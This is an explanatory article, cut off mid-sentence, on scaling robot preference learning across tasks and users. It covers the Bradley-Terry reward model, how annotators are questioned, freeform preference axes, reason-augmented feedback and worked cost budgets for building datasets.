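# Scaling robot preference learning to many tasks and many users

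## How robots learn from comparisons, and how small the studies have been

Preference learning teaches a robot what people want by asking them to compare its attempts at a task. A person watches two attempts and says which is better. A program fits a scoring rule to many such answers, and the robot then trains until its attempts score well. Engineers use this method when they cannot write the goal as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Someone would have to express "clean" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough formula may satisfy it without doing what people wanted. People can usually recognise a good attempt even when they cannot define one or perform the task themselves.

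A robot sold to the public would encounter a great many tasks and people. Experiments so far have been much smaller, and some have used computer scripts in place of people.

### From two attempts to a trained robot

A policy is the learned rule that maps a robot's observations to its actions. A rollout is one run of a policy, on a physical robot or in simulation. Each rollout produces a trajectory, the record of what the robot observed and did from start to end. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory. An annotator is anyone who labels trajectories, whether or not they will use the robot. A user is a person whose preferences the robot should serve. The distinction matters because in most studies the annotators are not the users.

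The pipeline has five steps:

1. Collect trajectories. Researchers run a policy and store what happens. The first policy can be useless: Christiano and colleagues began with one that acted at random. Others take trajectories from existing public datasets, as Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, did.
2. Show pairs. Software plays two trajectories, or two segments, to an annotator. One such pair is a comparison.
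3. Record labels. The annotator picks one side or calls a tie, and the program stores the answer as a preference label. Christiano and colleagues also let annotators say that they could not compare the two, and they threw those pairs away.
4. Fit a reward model. This is a model, usually a neural network, that gives any trajectory a score. Training adjusts it until the trajectories people preferred tend to score higher.
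5. Train a policy on the scores. The policy practises, the reward model scores what it does, and training shifts the policy towards behaviour that scores well.

Step 2 doesn't specify which pairs to show. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent out for labeling the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. The aim is to use human time where the predictions are uncertain. They call the rule a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

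The last step, training the policy, varies more between studies. Christiano and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error over a very large number of rollouts. This is practical in simulation but nearly impossible on a physical arm. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) work mainly with real robots, so in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* they write each trajectory's scores into the policy's instructions and train the policy to reproduce the behaviour that earned those scores. When the robot runs, they put high scores in the instructions.

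It also matters whether the steps run once or repeat. In the 2017 experiments they ran side by side, so annotators always saw fresh behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered comparisons only at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless identical rallies. It had reached situations that nobody had labelled. A dataset that researchers collect only once carries the same risk, however many labels it holds. The risk seems smaller when the policy also trains only on stored trajectories, because it has less opportunity to reach unlabelled situations. Yuan and colleagues trained policies this way on three simulated driving tasks, and the policies succeeded 71% of the time with crowd workers' labels, compared with 70% with a carefully hand-written reward.

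### The Bradley-Terry model

Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of this work uses one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the reward model's score of trajectory A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8. The sigmoid of 0.8 is about 0.69, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick A about 69% of the time.

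Training compares that prediction with the label. The penalty, or log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the annotator actually chose:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the annotator picks A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator picks B, it is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. A tie counts as half a vote for each, giving a loss of about 0.77. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over all labels. Each vote changes the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the option that wasn't picked, which here is 0.31 for a vote for A, which widens the gap, and 0.69 for a vote for B, which narrows it.

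In Christiano and colleagues' version, the reward model scores every moment, and r(A) is the sum of those scores over the clip. The annotator gives one answer about a whole clip without saying which moment decided it. The reward model has to infer that from many clips, because the policy needs a score at each moment to learn.

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same probability, 0.69, as scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores to a mean of zero before training a policy on them. The formula also treats a split vote as a sign that two trajectories are close in quality, and it has no term for people who want different things.

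The plain formula needs adjusting for careless clicks. When two trajectories' scores differ by 5, it gives the lower-scoring one a less than 1% probability of being chosen, so one mistaken click produces a loss of about 5. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps every prediction between 5% and 95% and reduces the loss from the same click to about 2.9.

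### What the 2017 experiments established

Christiano and colleagues credit the basic approach to Riad Akrour and co-workers, who in 2012 and 2014 used comparisons of whole trajectories to train systems on small problems where researchers could list the relevant features by hand. In 2017, Christiano's team at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the hand-made features with neural networks and the whole trajectories with clips of one to two seconds. They gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons using less than ten times as much human time.

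"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested learning from comparisons on eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, and on seven Atari games. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared clips, taking three to five seconds per comparison. Each robot task took 700 comparisons and each game took 5,500, which came to between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task. The researchers hid each task's known reward from the learner and used it to check the results.

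With 700 human labels, the policy did nearly as well on the robot tasks as it did with the true reward. The games were harder, and with human labels the policy never learned to beat the first level of Qbert. The team also trained with synthetic labels, for which a program always picked the segment with the higher true reward. Human labels did better than synthetic ones on one robot task, where annotators had been told to favour a four-legged robot that stood upright. This guided the learner better than the official reward's bonus for staying upright. On the other robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient.

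The best-remembered result is a backflip, for which nobody had a reward formula. A simulated hopper learned to do one flip after another and land on its foot from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

This is strong evidence about labels, and later work has built on it, but it is weaker evidence about people. Each curve for human labels comes from a single run, whereas the curves for synthetic labels average several. One author supplied the labels for two of the eight robot tasks, and the authors also labelled the backflip and the other new behaviours. The contractors judged progress towards a goal that somebody else had written down. The experiments therefore show that a modest number of comparisons can recover one stated goal, but they do not test what happens when the people giving the answers have goals of their own.

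### More labels, more people, more tasks

"Scaling up" preference learning can mean any of three things, and achieving one does not guarantee the others.

Extra labels improve the estimate of one scoring rule, but the gains can run out quickly within a single task. With 1,400 synthetic labels on the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues' policies did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, so more labels could add little. One line of research, which includes work by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues in 2017, tries to use fewer labels by choosing the comparisons more cleverly. This saves annotators' time but doesn't add people or tasks.

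Collecting more labels also doesn't show whether people share the same preference. Suppose 69 of 100 answers about the earlier pair favour A. Everybody might find it a close call and lean slightly towards A, or 69 people might firmly want A while 31 just as firmly want B. The formula fits a gap of 0.8 in both cases. With 10,000 answers split the same way, the standard error on that gap falls from about 0.22 to about 0.02, but telling the two cases apart still requires a record of who gave each label and several labels from each person.

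With a fixed budget, adding people means collecting fewer labels from each. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, simulated 30 users who each gave 50 or 100 labels per task, and found that reward models shared among similar users served them better than a separate model for each. What extra people contribute also depends on their instructions. Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 crowd workers and gave them detailed rules. In the walking task, for example, workers had to prefer a robot that walks normally to one that is about to fall, even if the falling robot has travelled further. Yuan and colleagues also checked the work against experts' labels and discarded any below an accuracy threshold. This is a sensible way to get clean data about a fixed criterion, but annotators who all follow the same rules supply something close to a single point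 of view.

Tasks are the third kind, and here the arbitrary zero point causes a problem. If researchers fit one reward model to folding shorts and another to plating toast, a score of 1.2 from the first can't be compared with a score of 1.2 from the second. Labels for shorts help with toast only if the two tasks share some part of the model and what it learns carries over. Without any carry-over, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of tasks. At 700 comparisons per task, a hundred tasks would need 70,000. Experiments have to test whether learning carries over, because a large total number of labels doesn't show that it does.

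Research on assistive and home robots shows the tension between people and labels most plainly. Kim and colleagues divide this work into two camps. The first fits the robot to a single person. Their examples are PrioriTouch, a 2025 system from Madan and colleagues that adapts to users' preferences about physical contact with a robot arm, and a 2026 study by Shankar, Ding and Gao that personalises assistive robots using natural-language feedback from users with paralysis. The second pools many people's answers into one shared model, as Bryant and colleagues did in 2026 to learn where in a home a robot may politely park.

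Fitting a robot to one person at a time captures that person's own preferences, but few users will sit through thousands of comparisons. Kim and colleagues point out that US regulators require software validation and clinical evaluation for powered medical exoskeletons, and a separate policy for every wearer would multiply that work. Pooling data across users eases both problems but captures each person's preferences less precisely.

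### How large the studies are

The table compares five studies, including one not yet introduced. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers compare videos of simulated robots, then used the answers to rank six existing policies. They used the Bradley-Terry formula with one score per policy and did not train a reward model on the answers.

A dash means that the paper's main text gives no number. Totals are sums of the per-task figures.

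| Study | People | Tasks | Comparisons or labels | Robot | Real or simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | – | 8 robot tasks, 7 games, 3 new behaviours | 5,600, 38,500 and 3,000 comparisons | Simulated | Real |
| Yuan and colleagues | About 100 | 30 | 62,000 comparisons | Simulated | Real |
| Torne and colleagues | – | 6 | 1,279 comparisons | Real (4 tasks), simulated (2) | Real |
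| Kim and colleagues | 30 | 4 | 9,000 good-or-bad labels | Simulated | Simulated |
| Jangir and colleagues | – | 70 scenes | 8,749 comparisons | Simulated | Real |

The figures in the fourth column are not directly comparable. Kim and colleagues' scripted users rate one segment at a time as good or bad, so none of their 9,000 labels is a comparison. Torne and colleagues ask about several qualities of each pair, such as speed and smoothness, so one comparison produces several labels. In their toast-plating task, 295 pairs yielded more than 1,477 labels. Their row leaves out the comparisons they collected for a rival method.

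Three of the five rows have no figure for the number of people, which is odd in a field that depends on human judgement. Readers of those papers can work out how many answers went into the model, but not how many people gave them.

Yuan and colleagues' dataset has the most comparisons in the table, the most people of any row that gives a number, and a long list of tasks, but it is less varied than these counts suggest. Its 62,000 comparisons consist of 29 sets of 2,000 and one of 4,000. The 29 sets share 14 sets of instructions, because many are the same task with trajectories from a different source. Nine of the 29 involve just three simulated robots, which walk, hop or run to the right. Five more are Atari games and three are driving scenarios. The hundred people were annotators applying the researchers' criteria, so hardly any of them were users in the sense that matters for a robot in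 somebody's home.

On that stricter reading, no row combines many labels, many people and many tasks. The only row with a physical robot also has the fewest comparisons, with 1,109 across four real-world tasks.

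## What annotators are asked

How much a robot can learn from a few hundred comparisons depends on what annotators are asked about each one. The simplest question is "which attempt is better?", but careful annotators who have to pick one could disagree. Torne and colleagues give an example from their toast-plating task. In one attempt, the robot picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast.

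Researchers have asked annotators at least seven kinds of questions. The table gives an invented answer to each, where A is the gripper attempt and B is the spatula attempt.

| Question | Possible answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | A | Why, by how much, and whether A was any good |
| Is this attempt good or bad? | A good, B bad | Which of two good attempts is better |
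| How good is it, from 1 to 10? | A 6, B 3 | Why, and whether another person's 6 means the same |
| How much better is one than the other? | A, by 40 points out of 100 | Why, and whether A was any good |
| Which is better on each attribute in this list? | Speed: A. Hygiene: B | Anything that isn't on the list |
| Which qualities matter here, and which attempt is better on each? | "Doesn't drop food": A. "Clean": B | How much each quality counts |
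| Which is better overall, and why? | A, "because the toast reached the plate" | Anything the person didn't mention |

Some tools offer several of these; Yuan and colleagues' platform supports five types of feedback.

### One overall choice

An overall choice between two attempts carries at most one bit of information. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that it leaves out how much better the winner was and whether either attempt was acceptable. If both are poor, the annotator can only call a tie, which looks the same in the data as a tie between two excellent attempts. *CHOP* (2026), a study of robots avoiding obstacles, let annotators answer "both bad" but excluded those answers from reward training.

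The problem in the toast example is instead that nobody has told the annotators what "better" means. If half choose A and half choose B, the Bradley-Terry model treats the two as tied in quality. More answers to the same question only confirm the tie, and the scores don't push the policy towards either using the spatula or keeping hold of the toast.

Long tasks make this worse because each attempt has more parts that could go better than in the other. A robot setting a table might place the plates well but drop the cutlery. Showing short segments doesn't solve the problem because the two segments may come from different stages of the task, as Torne and colleagues note. They show annotators whole trajectories instead.

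People may also work out their criteria as they go. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, had 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated robot arm moved cans into bins, then interviewed them. One man first thought it essential that the robot not knock a can over, because it probably couldn't pick the can up afterwards. Then he saw it pick up a fallen can and changed his priorities, so his early and late labels followed different criteria even though the question on the screen never changed. Every participant put either safety or efficiency first, so "better" meant different things even within this small group.

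Annotators' criteria can differ from the researchers'. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true total reward printed above it as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the one with the higher total looked clumsy or indirect.

Researchers can word the question to try to influence which criterion annotators use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which three groups had the same training but saw differently worded questions. One wording encouraged annotators to judge a clip by the reward it collected, another by how far it fell short of the best possible behaviour, and the third was neutral. Anyone who publishes a preference dataset should include the exact question annotators saw.

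### Judging one attempt at a time

Unlike a comparison, a good-or-bad label sets an absolute standard. Kim and colleagues' scripted users give this kind of label. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a similar desirable-or-undesirable signal to adjust a vision-language-action model (VLA), a pretrained model that takes images and an instruction and produces robot actions.

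Success and failure labels don't show differences in quality between attempts with the same label. Torne and colleagues trained some policies for comparison on these labels alone. In the table-setting task, these policies learned to put things in the right places but often dropped the plates. There were too few perfect attempts to learn from, but rewarding imperfect ones could reinforce their faults.

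Annotators can also rate single trajectories on a scale with several levels. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on such ratings in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*. Kharyal and colleagues later proposed a loss that uses only the order of the levels, so nobody has to decide how far "good" lies above "neutral". They draw one trajectory from each level, rank the trajectories by predicted score, and average the squared differences between rank and rating. If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

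In a study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight people each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two simulated tasks and chose how many rating levels to use. They used between 4 and 12 levels, and some put only one trajectory in a level. The team trained separate reward models for each person, so a rating of 6 didn't have to mean the same thing for everyone. A dataset that pools ratings from many people would have to account for differences in how they use the scale.

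Researchers have not settled whether ratings are easier to give than comparisons. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the popularity of comparisons to an assumption that people find relative judgements easier. Kharyal and colleagues cite White and colleagues' finding that ratings took less mental effort. Kharyal and colleagues' own participants reported an average workload of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they gave no comparisons, so the figure doesn't show which is easier. A rating does require only one viewing, while a comparison requires two.

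Some evidence does favor judging trajectories in pairs, though it comes from automated reward models rather than human annotators. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) compared such models with human preference ratings on 1,000 test cases. Its own model's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.55 when judging pairs and 0.42 when judging single trajectories, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Every other model tested also did better on pairs.

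A slider asks annotators which of two behaviours they prefer and by how much. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) found in simulations and two user studies that robots learned more effectively from sliders than from strict choices. But a slider doesn't separate criteria. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) asked ten people to compare clips on a scale from −100 to 100, with three criteria in mind: whether the behaviour was reasonable, whether the movement was stable, safe and repeatable, and whether the clip would make good training data. Someone who found the left clip safer but the right one more reasonable had to combine both judgments into one number.

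### Separate questions about separate qualities

Asking about each quality separately can remove the ambiguity. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) does this with a fixed set of features, and treats what people choose to mention as evidence of which features matter to them. The answers are clearer than an overall choice, but somebody has to draw up the list of features first, and it may not suit the people using it. Some of Lyu and colleagues' participants would have ignored specialised robotics measures. One paid no attention to the arm's tilt and cared more about whether the object was safe and the robot finished in reasonable time. Participants also said they would consider contact force and power use, which a video doesn't show, if they had the figures.

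In Freeform Preference Learning, a method from Torne and colleagues, annotators watch two whole trajectories side by side and write their own list of the qualities that matter. For each quality, called a preference axis, they say which attempt is better or that the two are equivalent. The training procedure drops the "equivalent" answers.

The reward model is a pretrained vision-language model (VLM). It takes camera images from the trajectory and a question naming one axis, and outputs a score for that axis. Because the axis is ordinary text, the model can learn that "speed", "fast" and "efficient" have similar meanings. Separate reward models for each axis could not share that knowledge.

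Write r(A | l) for the score of trajectory A on axis l. If an annotator labels one pair on K axes, the loss for that pair is

loss = −Σₖ log sigmoid(r(preferredₖ | lₖ) − r(otherₖ | lₖ)), summed over k = 1 to K

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the axis as an extra input, and the preferred trajectory can change from one axis to the next. Suppose the model scores the toast attempts 0.3 for A and 1.5 for B on hygiene, and 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B on plating. An annotator who prefers B on hygiene and A on plating adds −log sigmoid(1.2) ≈ 0.26 and −log sigmoid(0.8) ≈ 0.37 to the loss, a total of 0.63 for the two labels. Training can now move the scores on both axes in the right direction, whereas the overall choice left the model at a tie.

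As in Christiano and colleagues' version, the trajectory's score is a sum over its moments, but each moment's score now depends on everything observed so far:

r(A | l) = Σₜ g(o₁, …, oₜ, l)

Here oₜ is what the robot observed at moment t, and g is the network's output. The history matters because a single image of toast on a plate doesn't show whether the robot dropped it on the way. Torne and colleagues illustrate one table-setting trajectory, in which the scores changed around when the robot placed the relevant items. A reward model trained on overall choices instead produced a large spike near the end, when the robot wasn't completing any major step.

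The policy, which receives these scores in its instructions, trains on every stored trajectory, good or bad. Training maximises

Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, l₁, r(A | l₁), …, l_K, r(A | l_K))

where π is the policy, aₜ the action and sₜ the robot's current observations. K is now the number of axes that the researchers select for the policy. They rescale each axis to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one and round the scores to one decimal place, so a toast attempt might come with "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: -2.1". Asking for scores when the robot runs moves the trade-off between qualities from the annotator to whoever types the numbers, and Torne and colleagues list choosing them automatically as unfinished work.

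#### How well it worked

Torne and colleagues tested the method on a physical robot arm in four tasks, with 20 rollouts per method. The table shows average success, with 1 as the maximum. "Successes only" means imitating the original demonstrations plus the successful rollouts. "Overall choice" trains the policy the same way as the freeform method but uses a single "overall quality" score. The number of comparisons used for that score is in brackets.

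| Task | Freeform comparisons | Axes | Freeform | Successes only | Overall choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 325 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.77 (1,625) |
| Plate toast | 295 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 (1,492) |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 (1,336) |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 250 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.19 (800) |
| Average | | | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The toast row gives the clearest evidence that a shortage of labels was not the problem. With 295 overall choices, the policy never succeeded, and with 1,492 it succeeded in 2 of 20 rollouts. The freeform policy succeeded in 14.

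The cube result is less informative because the task tested whether the robot would use whichever bowl the operator requested, and a single overall score gives the operator no way to request one. Without that task, the averages are 0.73 for freeform, 0.40 for successes only and 0.39 for overall choices, so freeform still leads by 33 percentage points. The result for any one task is also quite uncertain with only twenty rollouts. On shorts, the difference between 11 successes and 6 could plausibly be luck.

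In one of the two simulated tasks, the robot had to put two objects in the correct boxes in the correct order. The freeform method succeeded 84% of the time with 70 comparisons, and the overall-choice method succeeded 79% of the time with 350. The difference in success rates is well within the error. In the other task, the stored data contained fast and slow trajectories for placing a nut on a left peg but only slow ones for the right peg. The freeform policy combined "fast" with "right peg" and finished in about 253 steps, compared with 392 for the overall-choice policy. Neither result tests the language component, because in simulation Torne and colleagues replaced the text input with a fixed output for each axis.

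The policy step matters too. Weighting the training examples by the average of the axis scores reduced success on the two-object task from 84% to 18%, even though the recipe for the reward model was the same.

#### What the axes looked like

The 295 toast comparisons produced 41 distinct axis labels, but many are different words for the same thing, and Torne and colleagues sort them into six topics. Plating quality came up 288 times, hygiene 284 times and speed 283 times, or in nearly every comparison. The policy used five axes. Open-ended questions seem to have led these annotators to a short, stable list, which a researcher could offer to later annotators as a starting point.

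"Freeform" is also a loose description of most of the data. In describing their labelling tool, Torne and colleagues say they fixed the axes beforehand for the table, shorts and cube tasks, so toast was the only real-world task where annotators wrote their own. Elsewhere they call the shorts labels freeform and report that annotators first focused on whether each fold happened, then on wrinkles and final alignment as the robot improved. Either way, the experiments support asking about several qualities much more strongly than they support letting people name them.

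Torne and colleagues found freeform labelling about 1.85 times faster per label than asking for one overall choice, because annotators watch the two videos once and then answer several questions. Giving a pair five labels would still take about 2.7 times as long as making one overall choice. The extra time was evidently worthwhile on the toast task, where five times as many pairs with one label each gave far worse results.

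#### What is missing for many users and tasks

Torne and colleagues don't say how many annotators they used. Their contributions statement credits three of the four authors with the real-world experiments, including preference collection, and mentions no outside annotators. If those three did all the labelling, the consistent topics in the toast data reflect a few colleagues who had probably discussed the task.

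They list the reward model's training settings separately for each task, with different image sampling intervals, which suggests that each task has its own reward model, although they don't say so directly. *CLIFT* (2026), a method for adapting a general robot model to humanoid tasks, instead trains a single reward model on labels from all its tasks, on the reasoning that ideas such as grasp quality and smoothness apply across them. However, that model's score combines progress, quality and safety instead of keeping the axes separate.

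The freeform experiments held out no users or tasks, so they don't show whether "hygiene" learned from a toast task would help a robot handle salad, or whether a new user would mean the same thing by the word.

### Adding a reason to the choice

Annotators can also make a single overall choice and write down their reason for it. Some robotics projects already collect these reasons but don't train on them. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities ran pairs of policies on real robot arms, on tasks they chose themselves. They gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, picked a favourite by any criterion they liked, and explained the choice in their own words. *RoboArena* used the 612 choices to rank seven policies, and a language model summarised the explanations as reports on each policy's strengths and weaknesses.

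To learn from annotators' reasons, a program must connect their words to the robot's behaviour. *PREDILECT* (2024) uses a language model to match each explanation to a fixed list of features, such as speed or distance to people, and to record whether the person approved. The method therefore still relies on a fixed list, although annotators never see it.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) does without a list. It addresses spurious features, which happen to accompany the preferred attempts but play no part in the preference. Suppose someone wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys, and in every comparison the large box is red and the small one blue. A reward model can match every label by favouring red, but it would then choose a small red box over a large blue one. More comparisons of the same kind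 can't correct this error, but the annotator can correct it by adding a reason, such as "because the box is larger".

Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each trajectory as a vector φ, which a trainable network produces. A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The trajectory's score is the dot product φ·θ. The method then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

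φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  
φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

If ψ pointed due east and φ ran 3 units east and 4 north, φ_reason would be the 3 units east and φ_rest the 4 units north. The dot products of these two parts with θ add up to the full score.

Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the reason part alone, so that part has to account for the choice. The strict version of a second term penalises any difference between the two trajectories' remainder scores. The looser version lets the remainder scores differ, but by less than the reason scores. A third term keeps the reason part from making up the whole score, since the remainder may hold other useful information about the task.

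Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulation with cubes of two sizes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for placing and pushing, and every reason was "the cube is larger". At test time they swapped the colours. They also ran two tests on a separate set of puck-moving tasks, one with a new task and one with swapped background colours. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred trajectory higher, using the strict version (guessing would get 50%).

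| Test | Choices only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Pick, trained on two tasks, cube colours swapped | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Place, trained on two tasks, cube colours swapped | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Four cube tasks, average, colours swapped | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| Four cube tasks from camera images, average, colours swapped | 70.5% | 98.5% |
| Pushing a puck, background colours swapped | 36.7% | 71.3% |
| Picking and placing a puck, a new task | 54.7% | 66.3% |

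With four tasks and direct readings of each cube's size and colour, reasons added almost nothing on average, probably because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so colour was no longer a reliable shortcut. Varied tasks can partly replace written reasons. Reasons helped much more when the model had to learn from camera images, which is how most real robots would see the scene. The model did improve on the new task, but only modestly. The test had only 100 pairs, and 66% is not far above guessing.

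Adding reasons also reduced the number of comparisons needed. In the two-task setting, 200 comparisons per task with reasons gave 73.3% accuracy on the colour-swapped picking test, while 2,000 without reasons gave 69.3%. With 1,000 comparisons, accuracy was 78.3% when a quarter had reasons and 82.0% when all did. If this holds for people, a large study could save time by asking for reasons on only a sample of comparisons.

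A program wrote all the labels and reasons in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. In the cube tasks, the reason was always true and always named the one feature that mattered. In the puck tasks, the program drew each reason at random, favouring the parts of the known reward that most separated the two trajectories. Reasons from people are likely to be less dependable, since Lyu and colleagues' participants missed details and changed their criteria partway through. A reason also wouldn't resolve the toast example, because the annotator must still choose between hygiene and not dropping the food before explaining the choice. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect, and say the method still needs testing on physical robots with human input.

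## What the data costs

To build a preference dataset, robots and their operators need time to produce trajectories, and annotators need time to watch and judge them. Which of these is the bottleneck depends mostly on whether the study tries to learn one shared preference or a separate preference for each user.

### The terms of the sum

For a dataset with T tasks:

robot cost = T × R × hours per rollout × cost per robot hour  
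labelling cost = T × P × L × hours per label × hourly wage  
total cost = robot cost + labelling cost + training and checking of annotators

R is the number of rollouts per task, P the number of comparisons per task, and L the number of labels per comparison. L is above 1 when researchers collect repeated labels to catch errors. The hours per rollout must include resetting the scene for the next attempt. In Torne and colleagues' experiments, a reset would have meant returning the toast to its tray or laying the shorts flat again. The hours per label include both watching the rollouts and deciding on the label.

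The table lists the assumed inputs for a worked example beside published figures. A dash means that neither Torne and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues give a figure when describing their data.

| Term | Assumption | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per task | 200 | 128 to 400 (Torne and colleagues) |
| Time per rollout, with reset | 3 minutes | – |
| Robot and operator, per hour | $40 | – |
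| Comparisons per task | 300 | 239 to 325 (Torne and colleagues, real tasks); usually 2,000 (Yuan and colleagues, simulated) |
| Labels per comparison | 3 | – |
| Time per label | 40 seconds | 3 to 5 seconds, for clips of 1 to 2 seconds (Christiano and colleagues) |
| Annotator's wage, per hour | $15 | – |
| Training of annotators | Left out | Five worked examples per task, plus at least ten minutes' play for each Atari game (Yuan and colleagues) |

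Prices are harder to find than counts. The most important missing figure is the time per rollout, because a six-minute rollout would double the whole robot cost. Yuan and colleagues say they paid their crowd workers, but not how much. Torne and colleagues chart their labelling times, but their text gives only the 1.85-fold saving per label from asking several questions about each pair.

Time per label depends heavily on how much video the annotator has to watch. Yuan and colleagues' clips last two to four seconds. In 29 of their 30 sets, annotators made one overall choice per pair. Playing all 58,000 comparisons in those sets once, with the two clips in each pair running simultaneously, would take about 56 hours. Whole attempts at laying a table last much longer, so the example uses 40 seconds per label. That may still be too little for long tasks unless the video is sped up.

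Torne and colleagues report one case where labelling costs changed an experiment. For folding shorts, they wanted to give the overall-choice method as many labels as the freeform method had, but stopped at 1,336 because matching it would have been "prohibitively costly". A full match could have required about 2,400 comparisons (ten axes for each of 239 pairs), or 27 hours of work and about $400 at the example's rates. The cost may have been prohibitive because researchers were doing the labelling themselves, and a project that hired annotators might have been able to afford it.

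### A budget for 100 tasks

Under the assumptions above, one rollout costs $2 and one label costs about 17 cents. The first column of the next table shows the cost of a dataset for learning one shared preference on each of 100 tasks. The second column shows the cost for the same tasks when each of 100 users labels 50 comparisons per task, so that the robot can learn each user's preferences.

| | Shared preference | 100 users' own preferences |
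|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Robot time and cost | 1,000 hours, $40,000 | 1,000 hours, $40,000 |
| Labels | 90,000 | 500,000 |
| Labelling time and cost | 1,000 hours, $15,000 | About 5,600 hours, $83,000 |
| Total | $55,000 | About $123,000 |

For a shared preference, robots account for almost three-quarters of the cost. Robot operation and labeling each total 1,000 hours, but the robot work takes longer to finish. One robot running 40 hours a week would need 25 weeks, while 100 annotators could finish the labels in ten hours each. A team that wants more tasks therefore needs more robots or a cheaper source of trajectories, such as simulated copies of real scenes.

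Learning individual preferences makes labelling, rather than robot time, the larger cost once there are more than 48 users. Each additional user adds about $8 of labelling per task, while robot time stays at $400. No new trajectories are needed because the existing 200 can form 19,900 different pairs. Even if no two users saw the same pair, their 5,000 comparisons per task would use only a quarter of them.

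Users' time is a bigger obstacle than money. Each user would have to give 5,000 labels, which takes about 56 hours. Some people might do that as a job, but hardly anybody would do it to set up a home robot. If each user labelled only ten of the tasks, the time would fall to less than six hours and the total labelling cost to about $8,300. The robot would then have to infer a user's preferences on the other 90 tasks from those ten and from other people's answers.

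The budget leaves out three costs that could change these conclusions.

- **Demonstrations.** Torne and colleagues started three of their four real tasks with 100 to 148 demonstrations each. A hundred three-minute demonstrations per task would add 500 hours and $20,000.
- **Training annotators.** Ten minutes of practice per user per task would add $25,000 to the individual design, almost a third of its labelling cost.
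- **Testing the finished policies.** Testing one policy per task with 20 rollouts, the number Torne and colleagues used, would cost $4,000. Doing the same for every user on every task would take 200,000 rollouts and cost $400,000.

The last figure is larger than the rest of the individual budget combined. A study can collect as many individual preferences as human time allows, but limited robot time restricts how many it can check on a real robot. It could instead test a sample of users, or test most policies in simulation.

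### Choosing the pairs that teach most

When labels are expensive, researchers can try to get more from each one through active query selection, which means choosing the next comparison based on how much the robot is likely to learn from the answer. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a version that generates new pairs of trajectories for people to compare. In a simulated driving task, this version found the desired scoring rule faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate new trajectories.

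Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, start from the same procedure:

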